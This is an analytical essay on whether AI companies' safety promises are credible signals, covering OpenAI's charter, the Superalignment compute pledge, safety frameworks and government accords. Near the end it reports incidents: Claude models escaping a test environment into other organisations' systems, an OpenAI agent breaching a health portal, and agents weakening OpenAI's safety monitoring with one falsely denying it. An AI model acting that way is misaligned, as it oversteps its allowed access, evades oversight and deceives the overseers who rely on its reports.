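*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an action can convey what words can't. In its example, an employer can't tell which applicants will produce work worth 2 and which will produce work worth 1. Education teaches them nothing useful, but an amount y costs the better workers y/2 and the others y. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education of 1.5 and 1 to everyone else. The better workers will get the education, because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1, but the others won't, because it would cost them 1.5. The employer can then identify the better workers by their education. The example depends on the difference in cost because, as the encyclopedia article *Signalling (economics)* points out, a signal that everyone acquires in the same way can't distinguish anyone.

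For an AI company the condition is:

cost to a committed company < benefit of seeming committed < cost to an uncommitted company

Suppose that delaying a product for six months loses a company $60 million in sales, and that a reputation for commitment is worth $40 million. A committed company also values the extra safety testing at $40 million, so it gains $20 million overall by delaying. An uncommitted company, which places no value on the testing, would lose $20 million. Only the committed company delays, so observers can tell from the delay that it is committed.

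Now suppose that good researchers start choosing employers by their reputation for safety, which makes the reputation worth another $30 million. A government also starts to regulate trusted companies more lightly, which adds $20 million. The benefit is now $90 million, so both companies delay. An observer who sees a delay learns nothing and goes back to even odds. But neither company can stop delaying, because a company that didn't delay would look uncommitted.

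So the more companies gain from seeming safe, the less their safe-looking behaviour reveals about them. The public can still benefit, because if the uncommitted company really does test its product during those six months, people get a better-tested product from both companies. But they can't predict from this what either company will do when the reward disappears.

### Four ways to pay

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions* through CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and new technology. The paper is meant to help policymakers judge the intentions of governments and companies working on AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will bring the sender a political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to follow through. It describes four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender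 incurs the loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Building facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later, often bit by bit | No | Continuing to account for the use of chips in data centres |
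| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes: it can earn some of the money back | Investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

The definition fits tied hands best. It fits sunk costs less well, because a company that has built a testing facility has already spent the money and does not have to spend more if it later ignores the results.

Whether these mechanisms work depends on who gains most from being trusted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies them to the much larger problem of how the United States could convince rival powers that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them as independent countries. If the rivals aren't convinced, they may start a war to prevent the US from developing such AI.

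In the model, the US is either restrained or aggressive, and its rivals don't know which. Suppose the US would lose 10 from a war, and an aggressive US would gain 30 from dominating its rivals. A restrained US will accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to show good intentions and so avoid the war. An aggressive US will accept up to 40, because it avoids the war and also gets to dominate later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive US would also deter a restrained one, so rivals in this model can't use sunk costs to tell which kind they face. Instalment costs don't help them either, because the US incurs those costs whatever it does later.

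The invented companies with the six-month delay avoided this problem only because both benefited equally from a good reputation. A real uncommitted company may well gain more from a regulator's trust than a committed one, since it has more use for the freedom that trust brings. If so, it will spend more to look responsible, and large visible spending on safety is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems.

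Tying one's hands can make a promise credible without revealing one's motives. If the US would lose 30 or more by breaking its promise, even an aggressive US keeps it, and rivals don't need to know which kind they face. A company could also sign a contract with penalties so heavy that it would keep its word whether or not it cared about safety. The public would benefit from such a contract but would learn little from it about whether the company cared about safety.

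Damage to reputation alone may be too small a penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the US seemed to benefit. Customers who get a better chatbot sooner might likewise forgive a broken safety pledge. Reducible costs depend less on other people's disapproval. In one arrangement that Patell and Guest discuss, a country hands assets to someone else and gets them back only if it keeps its commitment. But a penalty that looks heavy today could become trivial for a country or company that has become enormously rich from AI.

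They also consider what happens if the sender's intentions change. The rivals should hold back from war only if the chance of a change is no greater than the harm war would do them divided by the harm of being dominated. If war would do them 10 units of harm and domination 200, they can accept at most a 5% chance. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a company's word has a similar problem, because companies change owners and chief executives, and regulating too early may do far less harm than trusting the wrong company.

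### The system card and the chatbot that stayed inside

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote three case studies, on military AI, governments' promises about democratic AI, and AI companies. In the third, they compared OpenAI's publication of a system card alongside GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and how it tested for them. The three thought that researchers had received GPT-4's card well, but that it had largely failed to signal a commitment to safety more widely because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. In the rush that followed the launch, Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. The three presumed that OpenAI had tested ChatGPT less thoroughly than GPT-4 because customers were already using GPT-3.5, which was the reason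 Agarwal gave Heaven.

This convincingly describes how people saw OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI was willing to give up. OpenAI didn't foresee the rush, so we can infer little about its priorities from it. We can infer more from its choice to test ChatGPT lightly, because it made that choice with the information it had.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until another company had released something similarly capable. The three authors thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the kind of "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They classed the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic was giving up possible future revenue that it could not expect to recover.

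The rival explanation is that waiting suited Anthropic commercially. It was a young company, and a public chatbot needs servers, support staff and people to deal with abuse. By waiting, it could let another company find out whether the public wanted such a product and take the blame if it went wrong.

Two facts from 2022 support this reading. First, it was quite normal for companies to hold back a chatbot for ordinary reasons. Google and DeepMind had unreleased chatbots too, and OpenAI had reportedly shelved its own for lack of enthusiasm. Second, the sacrifice looks larger now than it could have looked then. The strength of the signal depends on what Anthropic expected to lose when it decided, and even the people who built ChatGPT expected few users. After 30 November the loss was obvious, but by then another company had released a comparable chatbot and Anthropic's stated reason for waiting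 no longer applied. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

On the other hand, Google had a search business and a reputation to protect, while Anthropic had no product and badly needed attention and money, so an uncommitted start-up would have had more reason to launch than Google did. Anthropic's founders had also worked on GPT-3 and could guess better than most people how the public would react to a good chatbot. If 60% of committed companies in Anthropic's position would have waited, and 40% of uncommitted ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an observer who began at even odds that Anthropic was committed should move to 60%. These percentages are guesses, but a ratio anywhere near the 5 in the example of the invented delay would be hard to defend.

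*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and that it later released models it described as among the most advanced. If this is right, the attitude behind the delay either didn't last or was never as firm as it looked.

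Anthropic held back a model again in 2026, this time publicly. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland, reports that on 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected partners access first so that they could strengthen their defences. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Its safeguards passed sensitive requests to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

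Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, this time when people already knew how much a leading model could earn, so in that respect the decision is better evidence than the delay of Claude. But publicly calling a model too dangerous to release is also a very effective way to tell customers how powerful it is, and a company that cared only about money might have held the model back for fear of being sued. The sceptical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* connects Mythos with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it considered the full version too dangerous. Dario Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who made the public case for holding it back, went on to co-found Anthropic. People who have twice held models back may believe in doing so, but they also know how much attention it attracts.

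### Altman's objection to the paper

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the CSET paper came out. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reported that Altman, a fellow director, met Toner and reprimanded her, saying the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach. He complained to colleagues that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's.

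Within weeks the dispute had become part of a fight over the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report, based on an unnamed source, that Altman set board members against one another to force Toner out. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. Toner left the board. In May 2024 she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in what Fortune (2024) called her first extensive remarks on the affair.

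Gwern Branwen thought the paper was only a pretext for removing Toner. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), he called the disputed part "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read". He argued that removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board, which Altman could have used to appoint allies and make the majority permanent.

The pretext theory can't be the whole explanation, because Ilya Sutskever, who wanted Altman fired, also disliked the paper. He testified in October 2025 that he had found it strange for Toner to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. At one point he had supported asking her to leave. Altman could have had a real grievance and also seen an opportunity in it.

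Neither man's objection, as reported, shows that the criticism was wrong. Whether a director should publish criticism of her own company is a separate question. But if Altman meant what he said, he thought that a few pages on OpenAI's reputation for safety, in a policy paper with few readers, could hurt the company with a regulator. That is evidence about the benefit side of the signalling condition. A chief executive who puts that much value on a reputation for safety has a reason to make his company seem safe whether or not it is, and outsiders should discount its safety statements accordingly.

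### Signals that are hard to fake

A signal can be credible without requiring a sacrifice if it is hard to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) illustrates this with animals. Some gazelles leap high into the air when they see a predator, which shows that they are agile and would be hard to catch. A slow gazelle can't do this convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators off with bright colours, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colours, and the warning becomes less reliable as more of them do. Rosenstock treats the sacrifice a signal requires and the difficulty of faking it as two ways of looking at the same thing, since both discourage pretenders, and adds that the sacrifice mustn't be too great for honest signallers.

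Rosenstock argues that a company's published ethical principles can't by themselves signal ethical intent, because they don't reliably accompany ethical behaviour. The people who write them may be sincere, but outsiders can learn very little from that about what the company will do once money is at stake. Companies can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by publishing a safety test that a model did well on and leaving out a related one that it did badly on.

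Agreeing to an independent audit is harder to fake, at least if the auditor can choose what to look at. But any measure tends to become less informative once people reward it. Rosenstock cites the story of a British colonial official in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. If governments reward companies for the length of their system cards, companies will write longer ones. Things a company does as part of its ordinary work, without an audience in mind, are less likely to be distorted in this way. What OpenAI chose to test before releasing ChatGPT is a good example.

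A company can't publish good alignment papers for years without employing people who do the work. But the papers don't show that the company would give up anything for alignment. Even a company with no commitment to alignment would have been glad to pay for InstructGPT, because the research also led to a better product.

### Whether alignment work is only publicity

Some critics go further and say that OpenAI's alignment work was only ever publicity, even Superalignment, the large project the company announced in July 2023. Defenders reply that a company interested only in publicity would have spent the money on advertising and lobbyists, not on technical papers and detailed policy research that few people read. The typical policymaker has probably never heard of Superalignment. In terms of likelihood ratios, they are arguing that an uncommitted company would be unlikely to produce this kind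 of work, so the work is good evidence of commitment.

The reply is reasonable if policymakers are the audience, but even then it may overlook that a company expecting politicians to start worrying about AI in a few years has a reason to build a good record beforehand. Altman raised the dangers of AI in front of Congress, which would be odd if he wanted only to avoid attention in the short run, but sensible if he expected regulation and wanted OpenAI to have a say in it.

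The reply is less convincing for another audience, the researchers a company wants to hire. They do read alignment papers, and some of them choose an employer on that basis. OpenAI's leaders seem to have cared about this group, since Altman reviewed a draft of Hilton's LessWrong post. But the review took him very little time, so it is only weak evidence.

A company with no commitment to alignment can easily profit from funding an alignment team. Suppose the team costs $30 million a year and attracts 15 strong researchers who would otherwise have joined a rival. If each of them is worth $3 million a year more to the company than it pays them, the team brings in $45 million a year, which more than covers its cost. So when recruits care about alignment, the existence of an alignment team is fairly weak evidence of commitment, however good its papers are.

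Recruits are much harder to fool than the public. Within a few months of joining, they know how much computing power the alignment team gets and whether anyone listens to it, and they have friends at other companies. A team that existed only on paper would lose its members and then stop attracting recruits. Even a company that cared only about recruitment would therefore have to pay for real research, so critics can't prove the work is worthless by showing that OpenAI benefited from it.

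The two explanations predict different behaviour. A company that funds alignment research only to attract staff will stop spending when another million dollars no longer brings in anyone useful, and will cut the budget if its rivals stop competing for the same people. It will also ignore the team's results when acting on them would delay an important product, unless it thinks enough staff would leave in response. A committed company would sometimes accept the delay even if nobody threatened to resign.

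## Kinds of public statement and what became of them

AI companies have been making public promises about safety since at least 2018, long enough to compare many of those promises with what the companies did next. Some companies made real sacrifices to keep their word. In other cases, the company worded its promise so loosely that no outsider could say when it fell due, so nobody can tell whether the company kept it.

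### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

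An AI company could hardly offer to give up more, but OpenAI makes every judgment on which the promise depends. Suppose OpenAI's own forecasters gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could answer that its own chance was 65%, so Anthropic was not ahead. It could also decide that Anthropic was not value-aligned, and no outsider could prove it wrong. OpenAI would clearly break the promise only if it announced that a rival met the conditions and then refused to help.

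OpenAI still used the clause to reassure people. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023 as rivals were rushing to answer ChatGPT, the company named the clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways it had tried to align its incentives "with a good outcome". OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which gave investors ordinary shares. In April 2026 it published new principles without the promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026).

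Altman may have given the reason on his blog that month, when he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This is a serious objection to the old clause, because two leading companies working together on AGI would concentrate power in a single project. It also suits a company that no longer wants to stop competing. OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026 with the clause intact.

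The company's mission statement has changed more often. OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the description no longer included the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording year by year. He found that it did not change in 2023, but that in 2024 OpenAI cut nearly everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The deleted text included a line about not needing to make a financial return.

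No one can clearly breach a mission statement, so the old wording was very weak evidence of commitment to safety. Its removal is slightly better evidence of a lack of commitment, because keeping one word in a tax return takes no effort and a company that cared a great deal about safety would have had little reason to delete it. But whoever made the cut was shortening the whole text and may not have been thinking about safety at all.

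### A fifth of the computing power

In August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI published a research plan called *Our approach to alignment research*. The company planned to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people judge other models' work, and eventually have AI do alignment research itself. It admitted in the plan that it was underinvesting in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. OpenAI did roughly what it had described. In 2023, for example, its researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons in GPT-2 respond to. But the plan included no budget or deadline, so OpenAI could have done much less work and still followed it.

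OpenAI's next plan, *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade, and wrote that RLHF would not be enough for them because people could not reliably supervise them. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would try to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale. OpenAI promised that over the following four years it would devote to the problem a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date".

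Less than a year later both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, they said, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly reviews. The sources said that Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals and that others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

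It is hard to say whether this broke the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise might have meant 20 units every year, 5 units every year, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and most of the 20 in the fourth. When the team ended after ten months, it would have been due about 17 units, 4 units, or 1 to 2 units respectively. A team that had received 4 units could truthfully have complained that it got far less than 20%, even though OpenAI was on schedule under the second reading.

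The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date". If the company's total tripled each year (again an invented figure), 20 units would be 20% of it in the first year, 7% in the second, 2% in the third and under 1% in the fourth. Many people who heard "20%" probably imagined a lasting share of all OpenAI's computing power.

OpenAI could also argue that it had promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to this one team. It had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". In the summer of 2024 Altman described the promise more broadly, as 20% for safety efforts across the whole company. That promise is much easier to keep, since it could include work on the safety of current products, which OpenAI's 2023 announcement had explicitly described as additional to the new team's work.

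OpenAI most likely meant the promise when it made it and stopped treating it as binding when chips ran short. It is unlikely to have planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, since it disbanded the team in the first. If it had given the power to other alignment teams, it could have published a figure, but it did not. Whether it meant the promise at first depends partly on when the shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have budgeted for the promise.

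Leike explained his resignation publicly on 17 May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for computing power. He was the person in the best position to know, though a manager who loses a fight over resources will usually think his team deserved more. He also risked losing his shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never used it, but people deciding whether to speak could not be sure of that. The clause is one reason Kahn's sources stayed anonymous.

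Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI also said that it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes's headline, *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggests a case for the move, though Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work next to the people building a model may well influence that model more than a separate team can. But they are also much harder to count, and without a separate team or budget, outsiders cannot check the 20% compute pledge.

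### Frameworks and the promise to pause

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea taken from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

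These promises are more precise than anything in OpenAI's charter, because each company named the abilities it was worried about, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A company would break its promise by finding such an ability and carrying on without the matching safeguards. But the company usually designs the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean, so outsiders mostly have to take its word that a model is below a threshold.

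Companies have kept some of these promises even when inconclusive test results gave them an excuse not to. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model. It had not established that the model gave real help to people trying to make such weapons, but it could not rule this out. Two months later OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. Safeguards like these cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists, but they cost far less than a pause, and neither company had to cancel a launch.

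The promises to pause have become weaker.

| Company | Original promise | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone; a delay if Anthropic is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release nothing rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing anything rated "critical" | April 2025: still a halt at "critical" until OpenAI has worked out suitable safeguards, but OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
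| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put a model on hold, or take other precautions, if it nears a dangerous ability before safeguards are ready | February 2025: Google's use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

All three companies now make at least part of what they will do depend on what their competitors do. Time reported Anthropic's change in February 2026 and quoted the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who argued that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while others raced ahead. His argument has considerable merit, because if the most careful company stops, the remaining leaders are by definition less careful, and the company that stopped loses its income and its influence over any rules governments write.

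But all of this was just as true in 2023. Anthropic had competitors then too, and a promise to pause would matter only if those competitors kept going. People who joined or trusted the company because of that promise were relying on it for the same situation in which Anthropic has now given it up. The kinder explanation is that Anthropic expected other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, and too few did. If so, the company misjudged the politics but may have been sincere.

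Anthropic also changed its policy openly instead of keeping the old wording and ignoring it. That was more honest, but it shows how little a framework constrains a company that can rewrite it. If every company may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

A promise that several companies make together should be easier to keep, since none of them falls behind by keeping it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make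 up a trained model, from theft. The White House set no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made up for this by scoring the companies themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for documents that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if these documents showed that it had kept that part of its promise, and 0 if they did not. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole group discussed the rest.

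OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

An average of 53.3% does not mean that the companies broke nearly half their promises. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without publishing anything about it, and for seven of the eight commitments nobody had promised to publish. The difference matters most for the protection of model weights, where a company could help thieves by describing its defences in detail. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was about 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but that can't be right. With 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.)

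Some scores are too generous. Four of the 30 indicators concern ways to identify AI-made sound and images, and companies with no audio or image models, including Anthropic, got those points automatically. Without them, Anthropic would have 20 of 26 points (77%) and OpenAI would have 21 (81%), so the order at the top would stay the same. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

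One indicator, whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, is closely related to the dispute over Superalignment. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot company, earned it. OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, and Anthropic did not. A company can therefore do very well on a test like this without publishing good evidence that its safety staff can get what they need.

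It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would surely have done that anyway to attract customers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. The members were mostly larger companies that already published a lot about their models. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether they had done anything they would not have done otherwise.

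The most convincing kept promise in the study was to share information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on this, because both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. The two companies gave an outside body a chance to find embarrassing faults, while 14 others that had made the same promise showed no sign of doing so.

### Seoul and the accord of 2026

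At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. One of their promises, which anyone could check, was to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, by which time 20 had signed. The Seoul summit therefore probably led several companies to write rules they would not otherwise have written, though at least one of the 12 documents, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was only a draft.

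The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. They made no exception for cases where a competitor acted recklessly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed, so their later revisions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul agreement. No organisation is responsible for enforcing the agreement, and a company can always avoid a breach by raising its thresholds.

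President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are missing. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, each company agreed to four layers of control:

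- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The last layer addresses a weakness that was plain at OpenAI in November 2022, when the outside directors learned of ChatGPT only after its release. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no new legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps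 into laws and regulations" over time.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

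These promises are much easier to check than those of 2023, because anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But a company could easily keep them without becoming any safer. They set no date for the auditors to finish, and a company could meet every December deadline with a contract, a list of staff and a blog post. The auditor's freedom to choose what to examine and to publish what it finds will be much better evidence of a company's commitment than the date on the contract.

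### Admitting what went wrong

Companies sometimes publish information that makes them look bad. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its AI agents had misbehaved, mostly in May and June. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

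These disclosures are good evidence of a commitment to safety when the company could have kept quiet, as a company without that commitment would prefer to do, but they are weaker evidence when it had little choice. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government, which did not hear about the breach until September, could have made it public itself. Information Age reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI therefore gets little credit for admitting the breach, and the three-month delay counts against it.

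Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are more telling. According to ABC News, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's own safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. Outsiders would have had almost no way to discover this. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but it also made the commercially awkward admission that it had no satisfying explanation.

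The number of cases is harder to interpret. Nineteen disclosures from OpenAI and four from Anthropic could mean that OpenAI's agents behave worse, that OpenAI runs more of them, or that it looks harder and publishes more. None of the companies has to publish every case, and punishing the one that discloses the most will encourage all of them to disclose less.

An outside evaluator can solve part of this problem. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report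 had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting in METR, an outside evaluator that then publicly criticised its report. But the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and someone worried about a race would want to withhold such details, but a company protecting its trade secrets would make the same redactions and give the same reason. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, which is still a good deal better than relying on Anthropic's. The August report also shows why the outside check matters, because Anthropic had described its risks in more detail than most companies do and was still wrong in a way that made it look safer.

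Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed. The statement appeared in an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so making the claim there carried legal risk. It is less clearly an admission against interest, because investors may welcome the news that a company's research is getting faster.

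### Two months without Mythos

When a company says it is withholding a model, anyone can check whether the model is on sale. Anthropic kept its word on Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release, though it released Claude Fable 5 only about two months later.

Outsiders have also tested the reason Anthropic gave. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation means that Anthropic had not invented the danger to attract attention, even if it welcomed the attention.

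The announcement also had political effects. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The next day Trump signed an order under which companies can voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces that order to the Mythos announcement. It adds that later in June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

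Anthropic may have helped bring restrictions on itself by warning people about its own model. The restrictions were a far larger loss than two months of sales, but they are evidence of commitment only to the extent that Anthropic expected them. The company could reasonably have expected some new rules after telling governments that it had built a powerful hacking tool, but it probably did not expect export controls, which no administration had used this way before. Other companies may also learn from the loss to describe their models' dangers more quietly.

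### How the kinds compare

The kinds of statement below are ranked by how easily they can be checked and, separately, by how much companies have given up for them so far. The second ranking would be very different if it used what companies promised to give up. OpenAI's offer to step aside would then come first, followed by the original promises to pause. The middle places are close, and a strict external audit under the 2026 accord would move joint pledges up the second ranking.

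| Kind of statement | Checkable (1 = most) | Costly so far (1 = most) | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model | 1 | 1 | Anyone can see what is on sale; Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales |
| Joint pledges | 2 | 5 | Dated steps are easy to check and vague ones are not; companies would have done much of the work anyway |
| Disclosures against interest | 3 | 2 | Outsiders can confirm some cases but not how many are missing; OpenAI and Anthropic both drew public criticism |
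| Safety frameworks | 4 | 3 | Companies mostly judge their own tests; they have paid for safeguards, but all three weakened their promises to pause |
| Research plans and new teams | 5 | 4 | OpenAI never published how it counted the 20%; it paid for a team of about 25 and much less computing power than the team expected |
| Charters and mission statements | 6 | 6 | OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold; the promise to step aside has cost it nothing |

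## Where inference from statements fails

A sincere statement can mislead outsiders if its author has no say in what the company does next. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines, and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders.

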